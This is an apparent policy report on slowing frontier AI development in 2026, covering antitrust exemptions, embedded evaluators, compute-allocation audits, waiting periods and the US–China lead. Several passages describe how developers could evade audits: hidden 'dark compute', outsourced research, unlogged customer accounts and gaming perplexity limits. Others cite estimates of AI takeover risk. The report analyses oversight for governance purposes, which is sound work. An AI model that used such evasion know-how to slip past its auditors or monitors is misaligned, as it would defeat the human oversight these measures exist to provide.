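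Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a much narrower exemption in July. According to Mills, it would cover AI developers that share information about threats. The cartel objection is weak against a bill like that, because the bill would not protect an agreement to slow down.

An expiry date doesn't guarantee that an exemption will end, because Congress can renew it. Congress passed the universities' exemption for financial aid as a temporary measure in the 1990s, then renewed it repeatedly until 2022. One of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted feared that accepting safety as a reason to restrict competition would encourage agencies to accept many other social and economic goals. Congress could limit this risk by writing a rule for one kind of halt and leaving the general law unchanged, though other industries would probably ask for the same treatment.

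Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposed another structure for safety talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington". Existing law leaves room for talks. Developers can jointly ask the government for new rules, work through an independent standards body, or report incidents to an outside organisation that warns everyone. With a careful structure, they might not need a waiver to talk. A joint halt would be much harder to arrange without a safe harbor, because the agreement to stop training is the main legal problem.

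The word "ruse" also implies that the companies know they do not need an exemption. But Anthropic's request for clearer rules predates the 2026 debate, and the *Buist* lawsuit shows that the legal risk is real.

Europe's top antitrust enforcer went further than the American critics and argued that competition itself reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360. Customers can leave a company whose models behave badly, and several independent companies are less likely to overlook the same problem than a group working to a common plan. The American carmakers' case supports this, since independent manufacturers showed that exhaust controls were possible sooner than the carmakers had told California. But customers mainly punish failures they notice and are affected by.

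### Public control instead of industry design

Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, and believes Amodei means what he says. But Karpf does not trust Anthropic to act on those concerns when they conflict with its business. He notes the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and was not worried enough to delay the sale. He also thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way.

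His main example is the plan for embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors have influence because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose severe fines. An evaluator whom a company has invited in has no such power. He also expected pay to be a problem, because he had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that would eventually apply for a job there. Karpf thought the arrangement would resemble the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with the energy company Enron, whose misleading accounts it approved before Enron collapsed in 2001.

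Sacks, who shares little of Karpf's politics, also doubted the independence of METR, the evaluator Amodei had suggested. He called it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". When Anthropic gave six METR employees this kind of access in October, it said it could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. Because investors, customers and officials can read the reports, the evaluators have some influence, but they cannot stop a training run.

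Public supervisors have some of the same weaknesses. They also earn less than the people they supervise, and some leave to work for banks. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 open warnings about how it was run, but they had not used their legal powers to make the bank fix the problems in time. Banking does offer an answer to Karpf's question about who would pay the evaluators. The federal agency that supervises national banks charges them fees to cover its costs, but it chooses and employs the supervisors itself. Congress could fund AI evaluators the same way, so that developers paid for them but could not dismiss them.

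By November, Amodei wanted the law to require embedded evaluators, which answers part of Karpf's criticism. Karpf would still object to letting the head of one AI company shape the rules for all of them. But officials need information that only developers have, such as how much their models speed up research. Officials can demand that information and check it against other sources without letting the companies decide how to respond to it.

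Karpf also cited Khan's view that the FTC could do much more with the powers it already has. For example, it can act against companies that mislead customers about safety. Such cases would discourage developers from making promises they do not keep, but would not limit how fast they develop AI, and would depend on Ferguson's willingness to bring them.

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) found that a few companies dominate several layers of the AI industry, and argued that an unregulated oligopoly would harm the economy, national security and politics. They expected competition rules set in advance to work better than antitrust cases brought after the damage, and thought important parts of the industry were stable enough to regulate even though the technology was still changing.

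Narechania and Sitaraman's aims only partly match those of people who want a slowdown. They thought that regulation could encourage innovation by companies that build on AI, and that the current market might be holding this innovation back. Rules that open up the industry could also help more companies reach the frontier. That would reduce the power of Anthropic and OpenAI but make a slowdown harder to organise, because more companies would have to comply.

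## Whether a slowdown would hold and how much time it would buy

Every form of government backing depends on whether anyone can detect cheating and on how long a slowdown can last before a developer outside it catches up. By late 2026, researchers had detailed proposals for detecting cheating but little experience using them. Most thought a slowdown limited to the United States could gain between a few months and a year.

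### Anthropic's conditions for a pause

In its June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic wrote that a company willing to pause would need several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, to agree to stop under the same conditions, with a way for each to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic expected that it would slow down or pause too on those terms.

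In their essay, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark acknowledged that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, that its chips have many ordinary uses, and that a developer that secretly kept going could end up in the lead. They cited the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles as evidence that rivals can learn to check on each other. Under that treaty, each country stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants to check what left. But Favaro and Clark noted that such systems took decades to build, and they thought the world had much less time to prepare for AI.

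Anthropic's offer requires nothing of the company until others meet its conditions, which nobody had done by December. According to the essay, a single company could pause immediately, but this would probably do little more than change who was in the lead.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later suggested that a pause might begin when developers reached common limits they had committed to, based partly on a measure called perplexity, and end when people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone". Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower scores are better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

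Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, supported Pachocki's proposal but noted that he had not said who would adjudicate. An adjudicator would be needed because developers can game the measure. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable but have infinite perplexity. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss a subtler one or be unsure whether an unusual training method counted as cheating.

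Agreeing on when to resume may be harder than agreeing on when to stop. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argued that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on contested judgments while companies pressed them to let work continue, and Westover expected dangerous development to carry on with "a stamp of approval".

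### Counting computing power

Most proposals for checking compliance start with computing power, because frontier research uses huge numbers of expensive chips, which are easier to track than ideas. The AI Futures Project wants companies to report regularly how they divide their computing power between research, safety work and customers, and to let outside auditors check the reports. Lifland (2026) argued in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every kind of slowdown needs this reporting, even one whose rules never mention computing power. Without it, a company could obey a waiting period on the computers that auditors see and ignore it on the rest.

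Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including the number of chip-hours and, depending on the type of job, who ran it and which model, code or data it used.
2. It sorts the jobs into those that could improve capabilities and those that could not, and converts the hours on different chips into a common unit.
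3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and describes around 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as not improving capabilities.
4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

In one example, a company that normally spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers would instead spend about 19% on that research and 51% on customers. Revenue from the extra customers could make the slowdown cheaper than leaving chips idle.

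The random sample in the third step makes large-scale cheating risky. Suppose 10% of the computing power a company reports as harmless is actually used for disguised capabilities research. If the company samples 30 projects in proportion to their computing power, the chance of missing all the disguised work is $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%. If the disguised share is only 2%, the chance is about 55% in any one report but about 9% over four reports. These figures assume that the company samples honestly and that the auditor recognises capabilities research from its description.

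A company could also leave chips out of its records, or pay another company to do the research or generate training data. Some customers' contracts forbid the developer to keep their conversations, so a developer might be able to hide research in such an account, where the auditor would have no transcripts to read. Dean and Larsen conceded that their basic method would not withstand a real slowdown, when companies would have much more to gain from cheating. They thought auditors could keep the error to about 6% with further measures. If that means six percentage points of a company's total computing power, a developer with a 15% limit on capabilities research could be using 21%, which is 40% more than its limit.

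### Inspectors in data centres and companies

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that auditors with extensive access inside American companies would be enough to enforce a domestic slowdown, especially if the government protected whistleblowers and punished cheating harshly. China and the United States would need stronger checks on each other, because a government can tamper with equipment and hide whole facilities.

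One option is a network tap, a device that measures the data moving between chips. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering a customer's question takes far fewer, so the traffic can show which kind of work the chips are doing. Engineers might also be able to alter data centres so that they can serve customers but not train models. If these tools were not ready before a deal, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips at first.

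Inspectors can only check sites they know about. The AI Futures Project calls unmonitored chips "dark compute" and wants governments to stop it accumulating before any agreement. Suppose a country declares 95% of its chips and promises to use no more than 15% of those for capabilities research. If it devotes the hidden 5% entirely to research, its research capacity is about 35% larger than it admits. The same hidden share adds proportionally more research capacity as the official limit gets stricter.

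Embedded evaluators can learn things that meters cannot measure, such as a team's plans or its reasons for running an experiment. They are less likely to notice work at another company, or a project hidden even from the chief executive. They also need records that the company cannot rewrite.

For a waiting period, that record could be a hash, a short code computed from a model's exact contents. Any change to the model produces a different code. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a hash with an auditor for each version of a model it wants to use. For a fixed number of days afterwards, its staff could use that version only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early to deal with a specific incident, and a standards body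 or legislature would then confirm or revoke the decision.

Filing the hash stops a developer from passing off a new version as one that has already completed its wait. But the developer could still use the new version before its wait is over, so auditors would still need a reliable account of what was running on the company's chips. Lifland noted two further loopholes. A developer could do its research with a competitor's latest product, or it could bring in research that an outside customer had done with the developer's own latest product.

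### Research that needs little computing power

A researcher can come up with a better training method at a whiteboard and test it on a small model, and none of these checks would reliably catch that. AI is also making this kind of work easier. In April 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which its models worked on whether a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The AI agents closed 97% of it, using about $18,000 of computing power. At $2.50 per chip per hour, $18,000 would rent ten advanced chips for a month, far too few for an inspector to notice.

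This was safety research in which people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. If developers must test small-scale discoveries at full scale before they can rely on them, a slowdown that limits large experiments will still hold back progress.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that better algorithms come from experiments, and that experiments need computing power. In its model, halving the growth rate of computing power therefore halves the growth rate of the length of task that AI can complete. If that length currently doubles every 3.6 months, it would then double every 7.2 months. But the assumption rules out a runaway improvement in software alone, which many supporters of a slowdown fear most.

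Rules based only on large training runs would also miss other sources of progress. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws were relying on the size of the main training run just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting models reason for longer before answering. Larsen and colleagues thought it plausible that existing base models were already good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which a limit on perplexity would not prevent.

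If developers stop training but keep researching, they build up a stock of unused improvements. If better methods cut the computing power needed by two thirds each year, as in the earlier example, a developer could resume training after a one-year freeze as if it had three times as many chips. Thieves could also steal the new methods during the freeze and use them in countries outside the deal. Larsen and colleagues still thought a temporary limit would usually help, because it would backfire only if the rush afterwards did more harm than the extra time did good. Limiting research as well as training would leave fewer unused improvements when the limit ended.

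### How a lead turns into time

The earlier example of a single developer with a three-month lead extends to any group and any lead. Suppose the developers in a slowdown start $L$ months ahead of the nearest outsider and work at a fraction $s$ of their normal speed, while the outsider continues at full speed. Measure progress in months of normal work, starting from the outsider's current position. After $t$ months, the outsider has reached $t$ and the covered developers have reached $L + st$. The outsider catches up when these are equal:

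$$t = L + st \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{L}{1-s}$$

The best models in the world are then at level $t$. Without the slowdown, the covered developers would have reached that level after $t - L$ months, so the slowdown has delayed the frontier by $L$ months, whatever the value of $s$.

| Lead | Catch-up time after a full halt | Catch-up time at half speed | Catch-up time at three-quarters speed | Total delay gained |
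|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 12 months |

Developers that refuse to be overtaken gain less time than the table shows, because they have to speed up again while they are still ahead. If they have a six-month lead and insist on keeping two months of it, they can delay the frontier by only four months.

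Recent estimates support each of the three rows. According to Amodei, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the first row roughly fits a slowdown that leaves one of them out. If a slowdown covers them all, the closest competitors outside it are probably in China. The AI Futures Project estimated America's lead over China at 4 to 8 months, and Amodei wrote that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

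### Copying, chips and faster research

The simple model may be too pessimistic because it assumes that the outsider can advance at its normal speed without help from the leaders. Chinese developers learn from American models through distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and use algorithms that American researchers discovered. If American developers stopped, there would be less to copy. The AI Futures Project therefore estimated that China would need about a year to close its gap of four to eight months, which implies that China would advance at one third to two thirds of its normal speed.

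If the outsider moves at a fraction $r$ of normal speed, and $r$ is greater than $s$, the total delay becomes

$$\text{delay} = L \cdot \frac{1-s}{r-s}$$

If the covered developers have a six-month lead and halt completely, the delay is 12 months with an outsider working at half speed, compared with six months at full speed. An outsider that is no faster than the covered developers never catches up. But a partial slowdown gives the outsider more to copy than a full halt does, so the outsider's speed would probably rise with that of the covered developers.

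Chip controls also affect the outsider's speed. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) concludes that export controls have substantially slowed China despite poor implementation. It also notes that controls hold back a country's whole AI industry more than any single training run, so a Chinese company can still produce a competitive model. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argued that closing loopholes in the controls and stopping distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with the companies these measures would hurt, but if it is right, the measures could double or more than double the time available for a slowdown. A government that relaxed chip controls to win China's agreement would lose some of that time if the agreement later collapsed.

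Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts America's advantage in computing power at about tenfold. If American developers cut capabilities research to 15% of their computing power while Chinese developers used 64% of theirs for it, the Americans would still have more than twice as much for this research, although it would be divided among several companies. A strict limit would therefore not necessarily give China the lead, particularly if progress depends more on computing power than on ideas.

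AI that speeds up research makes the lead more valuable, but not necessarily the delay longer. If the outsider follows the same accelerating path $L$ months behind, it still reaches any given level of capability $L$ months after the leader would have without a slowdown. However, in those months AI could advance from a useful assistant to a system that outperforms every human researcher. An outsider with far fewer chips may not accelerate as quickly, and the lead would then grow just as the most dangerous period began.

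Slowing down while improving security could leave America further ahead of China when the lead matters most. The AI Futures Project judged that American companies could not yet protect their models from a determined foreign government. If one of them raced to build superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Postponing one stage of its work may gain a company little time, as Anthropic's delay in November shows. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company moved the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race.

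The AI Futures Project used its computer model of AI progress to estimate how much Anthropic's delay of a training run would postpone dangerous capabilities. The answer varies widely with the assumptions, so the group reported the median, which was only two to three days. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. The estimate is so small because Anthropic's research continued during the delay, so its staff could keep improving their methods and use the improvements when training began.

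The group expected more from Anthropic's experimental 14-day waiting period. If developers followed such a rule throughout the transition to superhuman AI, the median delay would be about two weeks for the full automation of AI research and four weeks for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Each new model would trigger another wait, so the delays would add up.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same AI Futures Project model to look further ahead. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Because both analyses use this model, their agreement is not independent confirmation. In August, the AI Futures Project had suggested a wait of about nine months.

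Readers of StanislavKrym's post disagreed about what Anthropic was giving up. One asked whether the company had finished training some models and would have spent the six weeks refining them anyway. Another pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. A verified account of Anthropic's computing power before and during the delay would help settle the question.

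### Whether months or years are needed

In September, Amodei wrote that if pacing gave "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities, it could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The AI Futures Project thought a domestic slowdown could gain at most about a year, so Amodei's target is at or beyond what the United States could probably achieve alone. Gould and Bostock concluded that his current proposals would not reach that target. A regulator could lengthen the waiting period, but the US lead over China would still limit the time gained.

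Larsen and Dean estimated that limiting capabilities research to 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay the most rapid phase of AI progress by about a year. They thought this would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and wanted governments to spend the year setting up a longer international slowdown. In an earlier illustration, the AI Futures Project supposed that rushing through that phase carried a 75% chance of an irreversible takeover, and that careful domestic regulation might reduce this to about 40% while keeping America ahead of China. On those numbers, a domestic slowdown would be well worth having but would still leave an intolerable risk.

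Amodei is more hopeful about what careful work can achieve. In the November essay, Amodei argued that the danger depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what is happening inside those models, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. Companies can improve all of these within months. Mowshowitz accepted that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but complained that Amodei claimed without argument that they would be enough for much more powerful ones. The claim that safety needs many years is also a judgment, since researchers have no agreed way to measure how much work remains.

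The think tank IFP proposed a conditional approach that does not require an answer in advance. Governments would identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move people and computing power to other work, such as developing new applications. But the thresholds may trigger a response too late. Westover compared waiting for clear danger to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be worse than the driver thinks.

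Starting early also has a drawback, because developers can use up a lead only once. Time gained later may be more useful, since more capable AI could help with safety research. In August, the AI Futures Project's staff all supported an aggressive slowdown once companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Their median forecasts for that point ranged from 2027 to 2030. They disagreed about whether to start sooner. By November, Lifland was calling on companies to start as soon as possible.

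Even in August, the whole group wanted to try a moderate slowdown immediately. It suggested that companies start by devoting 5% to 20% of their computing power to safety research and publishing the results, with auditors checking that they did. A trial that small would use up little of America's lead and give auditors practice before companies had strong reasons to deceive them.

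## What developers asked for in 2026 and why no government-backed slowdown followed

AI developers asked the US government for help with a slowdown several times in 2026, so it is inaccurate to say that "nothing was attempted" that year. However, no government-backed slowdown is known to have followed by 6 December.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic says it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did | Conditional offer |
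| 18 June to 23 July | Members of Congress propose an antitrust exemption that covers joint delays | Proposed law |
| 28 July | Employees ask for tools to pace AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic then back them | Request to prepare, then endorsements |
| 10 September | OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory safety rules | Request for regulation |
| 12 September | Amodei asks for a narrow waiver, and the heads of three rivals support slower progress | Request, then endorsements |
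| 14 September | OpenAI is reported to be asking Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal | Request for clarification |
| 29 September | Six companies accept an accord on audits and internal controls | Agreement, but not to slow down |
| By October | Companies seek a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown | Request |
| November | Anthropic delays a training run by at least six weeks | A partial slowdown at one company |

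### The exemption in the defense bill

Congress passes a defense policy bill almost every year, so members try to attach other measures to it. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed an antitrust exemption for AI developers in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), dated 18 June and apparently meant for the House defense bill. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks submitted a similar amendment to the Senate's bill on 13 July, according to the Congressional Record (2026). Ten days later, the two senators introduced a separate bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act.

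Sponsors presented the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) mainly as a defence against China. In *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Schiff's office, Schiff emphasised distillation by foreign companies, and Banks called AI a race "that America can't afford to lose". Mills later described the bill as covering developers that share information about threats, but its text would also let competitors make agreements to delay or limit the release, use, development or training of AI. The bill could therefore have protected a joint pause, and the objection that an exemption might shelter a cartel applies to it.

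A group of developers that wanted this protection would have to take four steps:

1. They identify a specific risk that the bill covers.
2. They send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice that describes the risk and the limits they propose.
3. They begin the slowdown. The bill does not make them wait for approval.
4. If someone sues, they prove that they probably acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce the risk.

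The covered risks include AI that substantially helps someone build a biological or cyber weapon, disrupts critical infrastructure, or escapes the control of the people responsible for it. AI that improves itself is covered only if the self-improvement creates a substantial risk of one of the other harms. Developers that wanted to slow down just to give safety research time to catch up would have to connect their plan to one of these dangers.

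The three versions differ in ways that matter for a slowdown:

| | House amendment | Senate amendment | Separate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it protects** | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate a delay | The same | Coordinating or agreeing on a delay |
| **Who receives notice** | The Attorney General and the FTC | The Attorney General | The head of the Antitrust Division |
| **How officials can intervene** | Either can decide that the companies are acting in bad faith or unreasonably restricting competition, and go to court | The Attorney General can do the same | The Attorney General can go to court, where the companies must prove their purpose |

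Under either amendment, a plaintiff could argue that Congress had protected the talks but not the resulting agreement, whereas the separate bill protected both.

The protection is an affirmative defence, which means that the companies have to raise it and prove it after someone has sued them. Even an imperfect defence could change their decision. In the earlier example with two developers, the expected legal cost of 1.5 made an agreement worth less than racing. If the defence succeeds with probability $q$, a kept agreement is worth

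$$3 - 1.5(1-q)$$

to each developer, which is more than the 2 they get from racing whenever $q$ is above one third. Legal fees would raise that threshold, and either developer could still gain by cheating.

Proving an exclusive purpose might be hard. The bill allows other purposes to account for only an "insubstantial" part of the action, but a pause could save a developer billions of dollars in training costs. Plaintiffs would search the company's messages for evidence that executives welcomed the savings.

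The bill also lacks most of the safeguards that would make it hard to use a halt to hide a cartel. It requires no outside auditor and sets no expiry date. It keeps the companies' notice secret, so customers might not know that a slowdown had begun. Only the half about sharing information expressly rules out price-fixing and dividing markets, although companies that fixed prices would presumably fail the exclusive-purpose test anyway.

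One clause would have let the administration object to a pause because of China. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an arrangement likely to increase the covered risks overall, and those risks include a hostile country developing AI that poses a significant threat to national security. An Attorney General who believed that a pause would help China overtake the United States could therefore argue that it would increase the covered risks.

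Google is the only leading developer on the list of endorsements that Schiff's office published, though that does not show that OpenAI or Anthropic opposed the bill. Groups with very different concerns supported it, including the Future of Life Institute, which called for the 2023 pause, and the America First Policy Institute, which is close to Trump. Seven of the 11 sponsors and cosponsors listed in the press release are Republicans.

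Gold reported in September that senators had at one point secured the exemption in the defense bill. The official record of 13 July shows only that the Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", which here means it was available for a later vote. Both accounts can be true, because senators often agree on a package of amendments before voting on any of them.

The defense bill then met opposition unrelated to AI. Democrats voted on 14 July against opening debate because of the bill's cost and their opposition to the Iran war, according to an article republished by Sen. Banks's office (2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but only a committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). A month later, former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt was still urging Congress to pass the bill without measures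 that would hurt the AI chip industry (Tiahrt, 2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*). Legislators who wanted fewer additions to the bill would have had little reason to restore the exemption.

AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on the separate bill after its introduction. Neither version is known to have become law by 6 December.

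### What the companies said in September

OpenAI made the first of the month's requests. It asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before adjourning, including testing standards, independent assessments, incident reports and checks that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). These rules could delay a product but would not necessarily slow the research behind it.

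On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and asked for a waiver covering certain safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. This was the closest the industry came in public to a common position, but the idea they endorsed can mean anything from a two-week wait to a year without new models, so they could all support Amodei and still disagree about what to do.

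Two days later, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* that OpenAI wanted Congress to clarify whether rivals could legally coordinate a slowdown. This request was more cautious than Amodei's, because a company can ask whether a plan is legal without saying it needs an exemption or intends to go ahead. But Congress was an odd choice, because a letter from legislators would not bind a court, so a useful answer would require a new law. The Justice Department can answer such questions more quickly, but only about a specific plan.

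OpenAI then weakened the case for urgency. By 15 September, Altman had said that the company would slow down without waiting for Congress and that pacing was different from stopping, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026). OpenAI may have been consistent, since it could slow its own work immediately while asking whether it could make a binding deal with its rivals. But an official who wanted to do nothing could still point out that the company had said it did not need to wait.

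### How Washington replied

President Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate Republicans refused the companies' requests. Trump said in September that he was unconcerned about AI risks. On 15 September, two Senate Republicans dismissed the idea of an antitrust exemption for safety discussions (Mark, 2026, *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'*). The same day, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption.

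The senators reacted this way less than two months after several of their fellow Republicans had sponsored an exemption for joint delays. The July bill's sponsors had talked about Chinese espionage, while the September requests were openly about slowing American companies down. Republicans could easily support the bill and reject the requests, even though the legal protection might be much the same. Opinion in Congress was also less settled than the refusals suggest. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found that Democrats generally wanted stricter rules than Republicans, but that members disagreed widely within both parties.

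Subscribers filed the *Buist* lawsuit on 18 September. Trump and six companies agreed 11 days later to the voluntary accord, which covered audits and internal controls but not the pace of development.

The companies then made their largest known request. According to Law360, they approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Amodei had publicly asked for permission to hold certain conversations, whereas this exemption would protect the slowdown itself. The administration called the proposal "moat-digging".

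By early December the companies had no exemption, and Congress had passed none of the bills that would let a regulator block dangerous models. The companies had only just accepted deadlines for hiring auditors under the September accord. Lawyers were still debating whether developers needed special protection, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had shown in mid-November. Anthropic arranged its delay alone and continued its research during it.

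### Whether the requests came too late

Congress had little time to act on the September requests. Amodei's essay appeared less than four months before 3 January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse, and a national election fell in between. Congress usually needs much longer to create an antitrust exemption. In 2011, members introduced a major bill to protect the sharing of cyber threat information, but Congress did not pass a law with that protection until 2015.

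But some groundwork for the exemption existed before September. Latta's text was ready in June, and Anthropic had asked regulators in 2023 to clarify the law on safety coordination. The executive branch could also move quickly when it wanted to. It forced Anthropic to take two models offline in June, and Trump reached the September accord 17 days after Amodei's essay came out. Lateness can explain why there was no new law by December, but not why Trump used his meeting with the companies to secure audits rather than a trial slowdown.

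### How much the race with China mattered

The July bill shows how strongly the race with China shaped the debate. Its sponsors wrote a clause that could protect a pause in American AI development, but they presented the bill as a way to keep America ahead. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Sen. Schiff's office also cites a White House accusation that China was copying American models on an industrial scale. Politicians who described AI in these terms would have had trouble defending a slowdown to voters.

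The administration was, however, willing to accept some delay when officials could see a specific security risk, such as a model that could break into computer systems. Its June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI cost both companies sales while their Chinese competitors carried on. The United States also agreed to a regular dialogue with China on AI.

Competition with China is a much better argument against a long slowdown than a short one. If America's lead was at least four months, the low end of the AI Futures Project's estimate, a 60-day waiting period would have left it ahead even if China had not slowed at all and every American developer had lost the full 60 days. The administration could have agreed to a trial of that length and refused to extend it.

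### Distrust of the companies

Ferguson's remarks and the "moat-digging" reply show that officials distrusted the companies' motives. That distrust explains why the administration refused an exemption better than it explains why it did not mandate a slowdown. An official who expects developers to abuse permission to cooperate has a reason to regulate them directly, perhaps with rules they dislike, yet the administration proposed no binding slowdown. A simpler explanation for both decisions is that Trump and his advisers did not think the danger was serious enough. Sacks called the fears a panic, and an official who agreed would turn down even an obviously sincere request.

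The companies could have tested the two explanations by proposing something that clearly hurt them, such as a waiting period with heavy fines, no exemption and no new burdens on smaller competitors. An official worried only about cartels would have had little reason to object, while one who thought AI was safe would have refused anyway. Amodei's November proposal for a waiting period came fairly close, but he made it after the main refusals.

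### Disagreement among the developers

The developers asked officials for different things. Amodei wanted a waiver. OpenAI wanted clarification but then said it would not wait for it, and its policy chief said its cooperation with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not needed a waiver. Google had backed the July bill, and Nvidia opposed any new rules.

Much of this disagreement may have arisen because people were discussing different activities, since sharing test results is legally much safer than agreeing to stop training. The confusion probably made it easier for governments to refuse, but it seems unlikely to be why they refused. Officials who wanted a slowdown could have asked the companies to agree on one proposal.

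### Lawsuits and the fear of them

The speed of the *Buist* lawsuit supports the view that legal risk prevented private agreements. Subscribers sued six days after a public exchange that involved no contract, so a company's lawyers could reasonably expect a contract to attract more plaintiffs.

Legal risk cannot explain why the government did not act, because officials could have removed that risk. It also leaves much of the companies' behaviour unexplained. Antitrust law allowed each company to slow down independently, publish its plans for doing so and lobby for a law that would bind every developer. OpenAI did ask for binding rules on 10 September, but the rules reported at the time focused on testing and release. If antitrust law had been the only thing holding developers back, they would probably have asked for limits on training too.

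### The cost to investors

A developer's investors pay for a slowdown through later profits. Suppose they value a company at $V$ and discount future profits at a yearly rate $r$. If a slowdown pushes all the company's profits back by $t$ years, it costs them

$$V\left(1 - \frac{1}{(1+r)^t}\right)$$

At a discount rate of 10%, a three-month delay would cost the investors in a $1 trillion company about $24 billion, and a one-year delay about $91 billion. These illustrative figures are probably too high for a real pause, since the company would keep selling its existing models. But they show why executives might hesitate to pause, particularly just before a share sale, when a lower valuation means the company raises less money. Anthropic was preparing such a sale while Amodei was calling for slower progress.

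The same arithmetic can also justify a pause. A disaster that destroyed the company would cost investors the full $1 trillion, so the three-month delay would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of such a disaster by about 2.4 percentage points. Investors who accept Amodei's view of the risks might consider the delay worthwhile.

Anthropic's behaviour is evidence against the strongest version of this explanation. It delayed a training run by six weeks in November despite having prepared to sell shares, so a planned share sale did not rule out every delay. Six weeks is short, though, and investors might react very differently to a year. The money invested in AI probably limited what the companies were willing to ask for more than it limited what the government could do.

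### A request without terms

Nobody gave the government a slowdown plan that was ready to approve. The employees who signed the July statement asked for tools, Amodei asked for talks in September, and OpenAI asked for legal clarification. The October request covered a slowdown, but no agreed speed, trigger or end date is publicly known. Under the July bill, developers would still have had to tell the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and what they planned to limit.

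The developers proposed no detailed terms, partly because antitrust lawyers had advised rivals against the talks needed to work them out. It would have been circular for officials to refuse permission for those talks because there was no proposal, but their public objections were mostly about the companies' motives, not missing details.

Imperfect verification was a smaller obstacle to a slowdown among American companies than to a treaty with China. Researchers had already proposed ways to audit how American companies used their computing power, and a short trial would have given auditors practice. A treaty would have needed inspections that neither country had agreed to or tested.

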